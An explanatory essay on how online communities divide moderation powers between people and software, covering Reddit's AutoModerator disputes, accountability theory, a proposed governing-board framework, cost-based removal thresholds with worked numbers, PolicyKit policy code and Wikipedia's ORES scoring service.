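# AI Recommendations in Community Moderation: Who Decides and Who Is Accountable

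## Who can decide when software recommends a moderation action

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, edits and accounts may stay in an online community, and what should happen to the rest. *The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015) defines moderation more broadly as the "governance mechanisms that structure participation in a community to facilitate cooperation and prevent ...". Moderators remove posts, lock discussions, attach warnings and suspend accounts. Companies pay some moderators, but a great many others are ordinary members who volunteer because they care about the community.

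*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes machine-learning classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples to sort content into categories) as the first line of moderation on almost all major social media platforms, while people mostly handle borderline cases, appeals and the labelling of training data. After software classifies a post, it may produce a recommendation, an action that takes effect only if a person accepts it. Or the community may allow automatic execution, in which the software carries out the action without a person approving that case first. Many communities use both, so somebody has to decide which actions the software can carry out automatically and which need a person's approval.

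### One comment on Reddit

Reddit is a collection of forums, or subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators. In one subreddit, a user wrote, "fellow europoor here. i think i'll keep my body fat percentage up until spring". "Europoor" is a mocking word for Europeans, which the user was applying to themselves. AutoModerator, a Reddit tool that compares posts with patterns that a subreddit's moderators have set in advance, matched the word against a filter for racism and removed the comment. A human moderator reviewed the removal and reversed it. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) report the case in *The Gray Area*, from a study of 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 subreddits.

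Someone made the first decision before the comment was written, by adding "europoor" to the filter's list. Someone also chose what happens after a match, since AutoModerator can either flag a comment for attention or remove it immediately. Without the filter, the comment might still have reached the moderators, because any user can report a comment and Reddit runs its own site-wide spam detection. All these routes lead to the moderation queue, where a moderator can approve the item, remove it, mark it as spam or lock the thread. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators about this queue and found that, before deciding, most of them regularly leave it to read the surrounding conversation or the user's history, which a keyword filter does not consider.

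An author who objects to a removal can ask the subreddit's moderators to reconsider. Reddit, the company, has authority over the moderators and can remove posts, users or entire communities. Seering (2020) notes in *Reconsidering Community Self-Moderation* that in extreme cases the company has banned whole communities with no possibility of appeal.

A moderator's approval may not be final either. In another case from the same logs, AutoModerator removed a comment because of a word in it, one moderator restored it, and a second moderator removed it permanently. Cases in which moderators contradicted each other or a bot accounted for 13.5% of all logged actions, and 46% of the actions in those cases came from disputes involving at least one bot. These subreddits had all volunteered to publish their logs and most were political, so the rate may be quite different in other forums. The data also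 end in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they predate its widespread use.

If no moderator disputes an automated removal, that is only weak evidence that a moderator agreed with it. In some political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments for containing "idiot", including one whose author said they were "scrolling comments like an idiot", and human moderators rarely reversed such removals. Alipour and colleagues attribute this to differences in local culture, but it is equally possible that no one reviewed the removals.

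### Rules, cases and reviews

The history of the "europoor" comment involves three kinds of decision: setting the rules, deciding a case and reviewing a decision. Communities often assign these decisions to different people, or to the same people at different times.

Setting the rules includes more than writing the list of forbidden conduct that members can read. A ban on racism is a rule, but so is a filter that removes every comment containing a certain word, and whoever turned the ban into the filter made a choice that other members may never have seen. The same thing happens when a community gives its written policy to a large language model as an instruction, a method called "policy-as-prompt". The method is attractive because a moderator can change the model's behaviour by editing a sentence. But Neumann and colleagues point out that these models rank instructions, with the model developer's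 at the top, so a community that believes it is setting the rules is only adding an instruction to those already set by others. They also expect communities to begin rewording their guidelines to suit what the model can handle. They base these claims on argument rather than experiment, and do not measure how often this happens.

Deciding a case means applying the rules to one post, edit or account. Reviewing means confirming or reversing a decision that a person or program has already made. On Reddit, the reviewer is often just a fellow moderator. Alipour and colleagues examined 11,587 pairs of contradictory actions by two human moderators and found that the moderator who reversed the other's action had, on average, 51 more days of experience in the role. They call this a hierarchy of competence, but the difference in experience seems too small to support that description.

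Communities do not make these decisions in a fixed order. Moderators often write a rule only after someone does something that nobody had thought to forbid. Reviewing a decision can also lead moderators to change the rules, but it doesn't always. The moderator who restored the "europoor" comment corrected one case, but as long as the word stayed in the filter, the filter would remove the next joke that used it.

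Four parties can hold these powers. The governing board sets a community's rules, including what software may do alone. A moderator, paid or volunteer, can decide individual cases. A rater is a user whose vote on an item counts towards a decision but does not settle it alone. The operator is the company or foundation that runs the platform and its software. One group can have several of these roles. On a typical subreddit, for example, the volunteer moderators are also the governing board.

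Moderators and raters are easy to confuse because platforms call both "the community". The Global Network Initiative is an alliance of technology companies and human-rights groups. Its *Exploring Human Rights Due Diligence in Community Moderation Models* (2025), which summarizes discussions among members, distinguishes systems in which user input is a weight in an algorithm from systems in which human moderators decide directly. It also holds that operators keep some responsibility even when they take little part in individual decisions, because their tools shape what a community can do. Seering found no major platform company that had explicitly given up its final say to volunteers, though most volunteers never see the company use it.

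People can control moderation software by approving its actions beforehand, reviewing them afterwards, or only setting its rules. Under prior approval, a person must agree before the action takes effect. Seering describes a classifier that researchers built for Reddit on this principle, which flagged suspect comments and left moderators to decide whether to remove them. *Needling Through the Threads* (2025) reports that moderators who tried a tool for navigating long discussions likewise valued it as a second opinion, not as a replacement for their own judgement. Under later review, the action takes effect at once and a person may reverse it, as with the "europoor" comment. Under control through rules alone, people decide what the software should do in general and nobody checks individual cases. Later review can turn into control through rules alone without anybody choosing it if the review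 queue grows faster than the volunteers can read it.

Prior approval and later review differ from Grimmelmann's better-known distinctions between preventing bad behaviour and cleaning up afterwards, and between manual and automatic moderation. His "before" and "after" are relative to the user's conduct, whereas prior approval and later review happen before and after the software acts. A program that blocks a post before publication, with no person involved until the author complains, therefore works under later review.

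### Scores and thresholds

A keyword filter either matches a post or does not. A classifier usually gives each post a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, which is higher the more closely the post resembles past violations. The threshold is the score that determines whether the software acts, recommends an action or does nothing. A false positive is an acceptable post that the software marks as a violation. For example, AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" under a ban on transgender topics because the filter matched the letters "tren".

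Two measures describe how well a threshold works. Precision is the share of marked posts that really are violations. Recall is the share of all violations that the software marks. Suppose a community receives 1,000 posts, of which 50 break its rules, and tries the same classifier at two thresholds (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Posts marked | Violations among them | False positives | Violations missed | Precision | Recall |
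|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 23 | 90% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 45 | 55 | 5 | 45% | 90% |

Lowering the threshold catches 18 more violations but wrongly flags 52 more acceptable posts. The better setting depends on how much worse it is to remove an acceptable post than to miss a violation, a judgement the classifier cannot provide.

The community could also use both thresholds, letting the software remove posts that score above 0.9 and recommend removal for those between 0.5 and 0.9. Moderators would then receive 70 recommendations, only 18 of them correct. If they judged every post correctly, they would reject the other 52, giving an overturn rate (the share of the software's recommendations or actions that people reject or reverse) of 74%. That rate alone would not show that the classifier is useless, since nine in ten of its automatic removals are correct. But a tired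 moderator might accept every recommendation, and 52 posts would be wrongly removed. Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough.

Recall is harder to measure than precision, because somebody has to read the posts that the software left alone. The table also assumes that everyone agrees which 50 posts are violations. Alipour and colleagues asked six language models to approve or remove comments from the Reddit logs, and counted the last logged action as the right answer. The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 score of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without a dispute and about 0.51 on cases they had disputed among themselves. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for both outcomes, and a coin toss would score about 0.5. Newer and larger models may well score higher, but where experienced moderators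 disagree about a comment, it is not obvious that a higher score would mean anything more than better prediction of the last logged action.

### Who answers for a decision

Restoring the "europoor" comment corrected the mistake but left open whether anybody had to answer for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper about European government, offers a definition of accountability that fits this question. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or a body such as a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Formal penalties count as consequences, and so do a ruined reputation and the forum's power to block or amend the decision. If no consequence is possible, the actor is merely providing information.

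Several admirable practices do not meet this standard. The subreddits in Alipour's study let anyone read their moderation logs. Bovens considers this kind of transparency a very important precondition of accountability, but no particular forum has to examine the logs, and no moderator has to reply to a stranger who does. Consulting members before a rule changes is participation rather than accountability, because it happens before the decision. A moderator who approves every removal in advance has control over the software, but is accountable only if someone else can ask why they approved a removal and act on a bad answer.

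The actor is often hard to identify. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. He describes the result as "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". One moderator may have added "europoor" to the filter years earlier and left. Others kept the list without reading it, and Reddit employees built the tool. The removal appears in the log under AutoModerator's name.

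He says a forum can hold responsible the organisation as a whole, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what that person did. He considers individual accountability the fairest for judgement and sanctions. It is also the most demanding, because a community that wants it must record who changed the filter, the prompt or the threshold, as well as which posts the software removed.

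Neumann and colleagues take the stricter view that language models should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation, because the models cannot take responsibility for their output. The premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion does not quite follow. A keyword filter cannot take responsibility either, and communities have let filters act alone for years. Under Bovens's definition, accountability depends on whether some person or body must answer for letting the software act, and someone can be made to answer even when it acts automatically. Language models do make decisions harder to explain. A moderator can point to the word in a filter that caused a removal, but cannot be sure how a model will apply a prompt.

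### Volunteers before AI

Communities argued over who should hold moderation powers long before AI was involved. Seering begins his history with CommuniTree, a bulletin board that opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1978. Its makers disapproved of censorship and wrote the software so that the people running it could not screen incoming messages and had trouble deleting them later. After 1982, when Apple began supplying computers to schools, teenagers filled the disks with obscenities. The operators had to wipe the system almost daily, and within a few months it had failed. In 2005, the Los Angeles Times invited its readers to edit an editorial on the Iraq War, and vandals had overrun it by the end of the weekend. Grimmelmann argues that Wikipedia, the model for the experiment, survived the same openness because it had moderation.

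Some early communities tried to govern themselves. Habitat, a graphical world from Lucasfilm Games in the late 1980s, held an election for sheriff and then polled its residents on what the sheriff should be allowed to do, but that version of the system closed before anyone could act on the results. In MicroMUSE, a text-based world of the 1990s, a moderator punished a user's misconduct by immediately deleting his character and everything he owned. Other residents revolted, objecting that he had had no chance to defend himself. He still received a permanent ban, but a month later the community adopted a charter with a Citizens Council, procedures for handling misbehaviour and a limited right of appeal.

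Few of the larger platforms that followed copied this. Volunteers do most of the daily moderation on Reddit, Twitch and Wikipedia, but in 2020 Seering found no technical features on Reddit, Twitch, Discord or Facebook Groups for electing moderators or voting on rules. In large Twitch channels, bots carried out four times as many moderation actions as people did, while the split was roughly even in small and medium channels. So AI tools have mostly arrived in communities where a few people already wrote the rules, decided cases and heard complaints.

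Four questions show how any such community has divided its powers. Who sets the rules, including the word list, the prompt and the threshold? Who decides each case? What can the software do without a person's approval? Who can reverse a wrong decision?

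## A proposed design: a board that decides what the AI may do alone

Communities often answer these questions piecemeal, as when moderators add a filter after a bad week or the company changes a tool. *Assistive AI for Augmenting Human Decision-Making* (Gyöngyössy, Török and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the powers deliberately. In its Assistive AI framework, every community has a governing board, called the Board. The framework extends well beyond online posts, with worked examples that include drug advertisements, experts' public statements and loan applications.

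Nobody had built the framework when the paper appeared. For simplicity, Gyöngyössy and colleagues often write as if it existed, but they call it a "high-level abstract concept" and leave its implementation to future work. They have no error rates or user reports, so the case for the framework depends on whether its parts make sense together.

### From a post to a recommendation

If a member of a diabetes forum writes that a certain herbal tea lets people stop taking insulin, the framework's software compares the post with two knowledge bases. The board can change the internal one, which contains the forum's own rules, but not the external one, which contains laws, court decisions and general facts, including scientific findings. If a forum rule conflicts with the law, the law takes priority.

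The software uses this comparison to estimate a reliability score, which measures how consistent the post is with known information. The estimate can also draw on the post's links to other posts and on its author's record. Each author may have a credit score that applies only within a subject, so a member who has long given sound advice on insulin pumps would get no credit for it in a discussion of tax law. Authors can stay anonymous, but the board may give a post little or no reliability if nobody can ever hold its author to account. Gyöngyössy and colleagues therefore include a middle option, in which an author uses a pseudonym and the community can reveal the author's identity under its own rules.

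The software also tags each post with categories such as "spam" or "contains personal data", because a post's reliability score doesn't determine whether it breaks a rule. An accurate post may break a rule by revealing another member's address, and a forum may allow harmless nonsense. Each tag has a value, which is either yes or no or a number between 0 and 1. Readers don't automatically see the tags, which are mainly for the software and the board to use.

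The reliability score will be low for a correct claim that contradicts accepted knowledge, at least at first. Gyöngyössy and colleagues expect scores to change as new evidence gains acceptance, but the discussion may be over by then. The board decides how to calculate the score, so it could limit the damage by using a low score only to attach a warning, not to remove the post.

The software then recommends a set of possible actions. For the post about the tea, these might be removing it, adding a warning or asking the author for a source. A user or the board can trigger, modify or discard an action. The software can also send its suggestions to moderators whom the board has appointed. The recipient matters a great deal, because a reader who accepts a suggestion to ignore the post decides only for themselves, while a moderator who accepts a suggestion to delete it decides for everyone. The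 framework treats both as recommendations, and the board's policy determines who makes the final decision.

If the author changes the post's meaning, the framework treats the edited version as a new communication. The software has to evaluate that version even if the original was allowed.

### When the software can act alone

The board decides how much to automate. Gyöngyössy and colleagues suggest that automatic execution is appropriate if at least one of these conditions holds: the task is simple, the task is not significant, someone has thoroughly checked the possible outcomes, or a human decision would be too slow.

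Unlike the other reasons for automating a task, the fact that people are too slow doesn't by itself show how bad a mistake would be. If a task is simple or unimportant, or if someone has checked what could go wrong, the software probably can't do much harm. But people can be too slow for grave decisions as well as trivial ones. Later in the paper, Gyöngyössy and colleagues are stricter and no longer accept triviality alone as a reason to automate. A board may permit automated decisions only if people cannot keep up with the required speed or volume, and then only in compliance with laws such as the EU's AI Act and under "rigorous conditions", which the paper does not list.

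After an automatic action, the software must notify the board and "possibly" the author or other affected users, so a board could delete a member's post without telling them. The framework allows people to override automated decisions, but does not specify how an author would request an override, who would decide or how soon. Without such a procedure, review depends on whether someone on the board happens to read the notification.

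The paper's main example of automatic execution is hate speech. If the software tags a post as hate speech, it deletes the post and notifies the author and the board. If it finds only signs of hate speech, it notifies them.

This example fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Gyöngyössy and colleagues distinguish between clear-cut regulations, which software can apply by matching facts to a rule, and legal questions that require weighing one value against another. They think the case for replacing human judges is weaker for the second group, and they give the conflict between freedom of speech and human dignity as an example. Decisions about hate speech involve that same conflict, and a filter like the one that removed the "europoor" joke can't weigh the two values.

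The board could defend the example by arguing that it had already weighed the values when it wrote the rule. This defense works if the rule is a list of slurs that nobody may use in any context, but not if the rule forbids "hateful" posts, because someone then has to decide what is hateful each time. Gyöngyössy and colleagues also suggest that software might learn from earlier judgments how courts rank competing values, and they expect methods for this fairly soon. But a community would still need to decide whether to follow the pattern of past decisions in a new case.

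The best argument Gyöngyössy and colleagues give for letting software act alone is that it is unrealistic to expect enough people to filter a flood of automatically generated fake news. It is hard to disagree. But a flood of near-identical posts is a good reason to let software act on those posts, not to let it decide every accusation of hate speech in a forum that receives three a week. They also accept that credit scoring, another of their examples, cannot be fully automatic, citing the SCHUFA judgment of the EU's Court of Justice.

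### New rules and checks on the board

The software can also propose rules. Suppose the diabetes forum's moderators have removed thirty posts that told members to stop a prescribed treatment, although no rule covers such advice. The software could detect the pattern and propose a rule against it. If the board accepts, the rule enters the internal knowledge base. If the board refuses, it may lower the relevance or reliability of the data behind the proposal so that the software stops suggesting the rule.

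Marking down the evidence is a strange way to record a refusal. The board may have rejected the ban because it was unnecessary or badly worded, even though the evidence behind it was sound. The reliability scores draw on the same knowledge base, so marking down good evidence could distort how the software scores later posts. Recording the board's refusal and leaving the data unchanged would be safer.

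Other rules can enter the knowledge base without a vote, because the software monitors legislation and court decisions and adds new rules and interpretations. A forum's board shouldn't be able to veto the law, but somebody has to work out what a judgment means for a forum about diabetes, and the software could get this wrong. Gyöngyössy and colleagues give the board a vote on rules that the software derives from the knowledge base, but describe no similar check on how the software interprets a new law.

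The proposed design includes several checks on the board. Boards form a hierarchy, in which the rules of a higher board act as a constitution for those below it. A higher board can overrule a lower one and change its policies. The proposal compares this with medical research in the United States, where a clinic's review board can reject a study that puts participants at risk, while the Food and Drug Administration regulates the products that reach the market. A board can also have consultants, who give advice but make no decisions, and independent auditors, who check its work afterwards. At a scientific journal, the peer reviewers are like consultants and the readers are like auditors.

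Courts can overrule a board too. The board has its own credit score, which reflects how reliable its decisions and rules are and should fall if the board loses a lawsuit. Its members may be anonymous if they remain accountable and someone has verified that they are human. If the software finds a likely conflict between the board's rules and the law, it reports this to the board or to the users. Reporting it to the users seems much better, since a board may not want to publicise its own mistakes.

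A court or a higher board can hold a board accountable in Bovens's sense. A credit score can't do this alone, because a lower score matters only if someone acts on it, and Gyöngyössy and colleagues do not say what a board with a low score would lose. They say the board is responsible to its community, but give ordinary members no specific power to question or dismiss it. They also note that courts tend to be slow, which makes a lawsuit a poor remedy for a deleted post.

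The framework doesn't specify who sits on the board. Each community's internal regulations determine the board's structure, and the board may write those regulations. A community could hold annual elections, but a forum's founders could also appoint themselves for life and name their successors while still complying with the framework, unless a higher board or a court objected.

### What a review is worth

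A board can get more help in deciding what to automate from comparing the harm different mistakes would do than from terms like "too slow" and "not significant". The rule below illustrates this with invented numbers and is not part of the Assistive AI framework.

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules. Removing an acceptable post costs a, leaving a violation up costs b, and asking a moderator costs r. Assume for now that moderators never make mistakes. The expected costs are:

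- **Remove automatically:** (1 − p)a, because removal is a mistake only if the post is acceptable.
- **Leave the post up:** pb, because this is a mistake only if the post is a violation.
- **Ask a moderator:** r, whatever the value of p.

So the software should remove the post automatically if (1 − p)a is at most r, which means p is at least 1 − r/a. It should leave the post up if pb is at most r, which means p is at most r/b. Otherwise, it should ask a moderator. If a is 20, b is 10 and r is 1, the software removes posts with p of 0.95 or more, leaves up those with p of 0.10 or less, and sends the rest to a moderator.

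The board has to choose a and b. With these numbers, a wrongful removal counts as twice as bad as a missed violation. A support forum for people at risk of suicide might reverse that for posts encouraging self-harm. The board can make this judgement once for a whole class of posts, and the software can then apply it to each one.

So far the rule has ignored delay. A violation can do harm while it stays visible waiting for a moderator. Suppose this harm is 4 for a violation and 0 for an acceptable post, so waiting adds an expected 4p. Asking a moderator then has an expected loss of 1 + 4p. Automatic removal is the better choice if 20(1 − p) is at most 1 + 4p, which gives a threshold of about 0.79. The threshold for leaving a post up rises to about 0.17, because the expected loss from a review is higher.

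If a post has a 0.85 probability of breaking the rules, leaving it up has an expected loss of 8.5 and removing it has an expected loss of 3. Without delay, asking a moderator has an expected loss of only 1 and is the best choice. With delay, that loss rises to 4.4, so the software should remove the post. It would wrongly remove 15 of every 100 such posts. These numbers support the claim that slow review can justify automatic execution, but the faster decisions harm the members whose posts are wrongly removed.

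The community could also hide the post immediately and let a moderator decide whether to restore it. The delay then harms people whose posts are acceptable instead. If being hidden for a while counts as a loss of 2 for such a person, the total loss from the review is 1 + 2(1 − p), or 1.3 for the post at 0.85. That is less than half the loss from removing it for good.

| While the post waits for a moderator | Cost of asking | Leave up if p is at most | Remove for good if p is at least |
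|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting does no harm | 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| The post stays visible | 1 + 4p | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| The software hides the post | 1 + 2(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.94 |

Given these numbers, slow moderation is a good reason to let software hide posts before a moderator reviews them, but a weak reason to remove moderators from the process. The hate-speech example in the Assistive AI framework mentions only deletion, though a temporary measure would often be better.

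Moderators make mistakes. If they decide one case in ten wrongly, the range in which it is worth asking them shrinks from 0.10–0.95 to about 0.27–0.89, even without any delay. Poor reviewing is therefore a reason to automate more decisions, but it may be an even stronger reason to improve the reviewing.

The probabilities can be wrong as well. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the basic rule becomes Chow's rule, a standard result from 1970. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), asking carries a penalty of 0.2, so the software decides alone above 0.8 or below 0.2. The decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, but a classifier's score is often a poor guide to whether the probability is above 0.8 at all. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) recounts earlier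 findings that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimated probabilities contain large errors.

Suppose that only 70% of the posts that a classifier scores at 0.95 are violations. Under the first set of numbers, automatic removal would then have an expected loss of 6 per post, six times that of asking. A board should therefore check a sample of its own community's posts before it treats a score as a probability. Even that may not work for rules that moderators dispute, because p is the probability that a post breaks a rule, and there may be no fact about whether it does.

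### When the queue gets longer

The cost of a review also depends on how many other posts are waiting, because each post the software sends to a moderator delays the others. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in mid-2023, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). That is 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. In the first example above, if the cost of a review rose from 1 to more than about 6.7, asking a moderator would never be worthwhile, and the software should remove every post with a probability above two-thirds.

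Lykouris and Weng, who study moderation as a queueing problem, argue that fixed thresholds are inefficient because they don't adjust to moderators' workload. On a quiet night, moderators could review posts that the software would normally decide alone, while during a surge they are sent more than they can read. Fixed thresholds also don't account for how much harm varies among posts of the same type. Two types may have the same average harm, but if one consists of mild insults and the other mixes harmless jokes with serious threats, a moderator's time is better spent on the second.

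One proposed algorithm compares two losses for each post. The first is the expected loss from relying on the software's decision for as long as people would view the post. The second is the delay that a review would cause for other posts, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. The algorithm sends the post to a moderator only if a weighted version of the first loss is larger than the second.

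They judge the algorithm by how far its average loss exceeds that of a benchmark with the same limited reviewing capacity. If either software or people decide everything, this excess can grow in proportion to the longest time that posts remain in view. With their algorithm, it grows at most with the square root of that time, for a fixed number of post types. So if posts stayed in view four times as long, the excess could quadruple without the algorithm, while its upper limit with the algorithm would only double. This is a mathematical result supported by simulations, and it assumes that reviewers always see the true harm of a post.

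An algorithm like this would change the board's role, because the effective threshold would depend on the queue. The board could no longer say that the software removes posts above 0.94. If a member asked why the software removed their post without review but sent a similar one to a moderator, the answer might be that moderators were busier when the first post came in. This may well be the most efficient use of moderators' time, but it would be awkward to explain to the member. A board could instead publish a few thresholds, such as one for normal periods and one for emergencies, and decide who can switch between them.

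Lykouris and Weng identify another problem with automation. Moderators' decisions are also the software's training data, so if people review only the posts between two thresholds, the software gets no new labels for posts outside them. It could wrongly remove every post containing a new slang word for months and never receive a correction. They propose sending some posts to moderators mainly because the answers would improve later decisions. A community could more simply have its moderators check a random sample of automatic removals every week. These reviews look wasteful under the cost rule because it counts only the benefit to the post under review.

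### Writing the rules as code

A board that has chosen its thresholds still needs software that follows them. *PolicyKit* (Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein, 2020) presents a tool that connects to Slack, Reddit and Discord and lets communities write their decision-making procedures as short programs. When a member tries an action such as publishing a post or renaming a channel, PolicyKit checks whether any of the community's policies apply. If the action needs approval, PolicyKit reverses it on the platform, collects the necessary votes and carries it out if the vote passes.

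Each policy has six parts. *Filter* specifies which actions the policy covers, and *initialize* does any preparation, such as choosing a jury. *Check* determines whether the action has passed, failed or must keep waiting. *Notify* sends people requests to vote. *Pass* and *fail* specify what happens after the action passes or fails. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, three randomly chosen members must vote on any new name for a Slack channel. The change passes with two votes in favour, and fails if it hasn't received them after two days.

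The thresholds from the last row of the table suit PolicyKit, because it takes a post down while the post waits for approval. The main parts of a policy for Reddit posts could look like this, adapted from the code that Zhang and colleagues published:

```python
def initialize(action, policy):
    action.data.add('p', violation_probability(action))

def check(action, policy):
    p = action.data.get('p')
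    if p <= 0.25:
        return PASSED
    if p >= 0.94:
        return FAILED
    mods = roles.get(name='Moderator').user_set.all()
    if action.proposal.get_votes(users=mods, value=True):
        return PASSED
    if action.proposal.get_votes(users=mods, value=False):
        return FAILED
```

Here, *violation_probability* stands for a request to an outside classifier. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar policy that gets a toxicity score from Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit. The policy publishes posts that score 0.25 or below and blocks those that score 0.94 or above. For scores in between, PolicyKit repeats the check until a moderator has voted.

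Even a program this short contains decisions that the board may not have noticed. If two moderators cast opposing votes before the next check, the program publishes the post because it looks for votes in favour first. If no moderator ever votes, the post stays hidden forever. A written rule such as "moderators decide borderline cases" would cover neither situation. Turning the rule into code means the community has to choose an answer, but the programmer may be the only one who knows there was a choice.

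PolicyKit treats changes to the rules as actions too, so raising the 0.94 threshold would need approval under a separate set of policies, which Zhang and colleagues call the constitution. A new community starts with a constitution that requires a majority vote for any change, and can then replace it. Gyöngyössy and colleagues leave open how board members are chosen, and PolicyKit offers one way to do it. Zhang and colleagues include code for a five-day election of a community's leader, which is valid only if more than a quarter of members vote. Another example, modelled on Wikipedia, requires candidates for administrator to have made more than 500 edits and been members for more than 30 days.

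All members can read the policies, and a log records which policy passed or blocked each action. In the 2020 design, a community could test a policy by leaving out the command that carries out the action, then checking the log to see what the policy would have done. This would be a good way to try out a threshold. But according to *Writing Policies*, part of PolicyKit's online documentation, the system executes an action automatically once it passes, so leaving out the command may no longer be enough.

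Not everyone can understand published code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyKit gives more influence to members who can program, and that others may be unable to judge a policy or spot a loophole. They hoped to add simple templates later. As of 2020, they had shown that PolicyKit could express many forms of government, but had not yet studied how any community fared with it over time.

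The board also depends on an administrator, who has to give PolicyKit access to the platform and can take that access away. No policy can remove this limit. If an elected board voted to lower a threshold, an administrator who disliked the result could uninstall the software that the board relied on.

*Modular Politics* (Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues, 2021), which Zhang co-wrote, goes further and proposes a common standard that would let communities on different platforms exchange and combine such procedures. It gives the example of an imaginary group of several thousand people who share news about sculpture. Some members post pictures that others find obscene, and the founders remove them in ways that seem sloppy and secretive. The members vote to introduce juries. From then on, a post disappears as soon as anyone flags it, and five randomly chosen volunteers review it. Jurors who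 want to remove the post must name the rule it broke, and a single objection is enough to restore it.

Some members still think the group removes too much. They fail to get the juries abolished, but win a vote for a bot that publishes how often members flag posts and how the juries decide. The figures show which rules confuse the jurors, the group rewrites those rules, and removals fall. The story is invented, so it isn't evidence that publishing such figures would have this effect. But it includes a way for ordinary members to examine how the rules work in practice and change them, which the Assistive AI framework lacks.

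Like the framework's boards, the groups in Modular Politics can contain smaller groups, which inherit the restrictions of the larger ones. Schneider and colleagues, however, put the platform's operator at the top, and all permissions ultimately come from the operator. The operator decides whether members can create groups, install new procedures or change existing ones. The sculpture group could vote for juries only because the operator had allowed its members to vote on such things.

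## Wikipedia: volunteers set the thresholds for scoring tools and bots

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that owns and runs Wikipedia's servers, has as much technical control as any other platform owner but leaves most decisions about content to volunteers. Its staff intervene in articles only in rare cases, such as when material breaks US law. Each language edition's community writes its own rules and decides which bots may edit.

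Wikipedia edits go live immediately, without prior review. English Wikipedia alone receives about 142,000 edits a day, according to *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020). Volunteers called patrollers watch the list of new edits and revert the bad ones, which restores the earlier version of the page. Patrollers need no special rank, since ordinary editors can revert an edit, and other editors can undo the revert.

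### How software scores an edit

In July 2022, someone without an account added the sentence "So, people don't have to see your ugly face" to the article on balaclavas and described the change as "grammar". *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) includes the edit as an example.

To score an edit like this, software compares the page before and after the change and extracts features. These include how much text the edit added, whether it contains vulgar or informal words, and whether the editor has an account. A model trained on earlier edits combines these features into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the edit is damaging.

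The score has no effect until another program uses it. Usually that program is a patrolling tool, which highlights the edit if the score passes a threshold. A patroller then decides whether to revert it. A bot can also use the score to revert the edit within seconds, in which case editors have to find and reverse the bot's mistakes afterward.

For years, many of these scores came from ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, which the Foundation launched in 2015 under Halfaker's leadership. Before ORES, a volunteer who wanted scores had to build a classifier and keep it running. Halfaker and Geiger know of only three projects that had done this for an entire language edition in Wikipedia's first 15 years. With ORES, any programmer could request a score for any edit without applying for permission, and usually got it in about a second.

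The service saved patrollers much work. Halfaker and Geiger calculate that, at ten edits a minute, patrollers would need 483 hours of work a day to check the 290,000 daily edits to all language editions. A reasonably good classifier can set aside the 90% of edits that look safest and leave almost all of the most blatant vandalism in the remaining 10%. Checking those edits would take about 48 hours a day, or two hours each for 24 volunteers.

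### What the volunteers decided

A community that wanted an ORES model asked the Foundation's team for one, and the team had to approve it. For models that detected damage, volunteers labelled a sample of edits by hand. The labelling screen hid the editor's identity so that labellers would not judge newcomers' edits more harshly.

Discussions about the labels showed that patrollers used "damaging" for both vandalism and mistakes by people who were trying to help. Patrollers wanted to respond more gently to those people, so the team built a second model, which predicted whether the editor had acted in good faith.

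Volunteers also found errors that the engineers might never have noticed. On Italian Wikipedia, an editor called Rotpunkt asked patrollers to list acceptable edits that ORES had marked as damaging. Within hours, they had begun sorting the edits by theme, including corrections to the verb "to have". ORES treated "ha" as laughter, which is common in English vandalism, but "ha" means "has" in Italian. The engineers removed the word from the Italian list of informal words.

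Other editors complained that ORES was biased against people without accounts. The team tested this by scoring the same edits again as if unregistered editors had made them. One type of model then marked nearly all the edits as damaging, while another could still separate good edits from bad ones. The second type was still not neutral. In one example, it gave the same edit an 8.8% probability of being damaging if its author was unregistered and 6.1% if the author had an account.

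People who used ORES scores chose their own threshold. *PreCall* (Kinkeldey, Gülenman and colleagues, 2019) presents a visual tool for making that choice and gives figures for ORES's model for detecting damaging edits. At a threshold of 0.5, the model caught 57% of damaging edits, and 35% of the edits it marked were damaging. At 0.3, it caught 75% and marked 12% of all edits, but only 22% of the marked edits were damaging.

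If English Wikipedia's 142,000 daily edits followed the same pattern, the lower threshold would flag about 17,000 of them, of which about 3,700 would be damaging. Patrollers might accept this because they could find three quarters of the damage by reading about an eighth of the edits. But a bot using the same threshold would revert more than 13,000 good edits a day.

ORES let developers request a threshold by stating a goal. A bot's developer could ask for the highest recall available with a precision of at least 90%. The developer of a patrolling tool could ask for the shortest list that contained 75% of the damaging edits. ORES then used its test data to find the score that met the goal. After the engineers released a new model, the tool could repeat the request and get an updated threshold for the same goal.

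Volunteers did not set every threshold. When Foundation staff redesigned Recent Changes, the page that lists new edits, they worked with the ORES team on the levels at which the page would highlight an edit. Patrollers can choose which levels they see, and the Foundation has adjusted the levels partly in response to their feedback.

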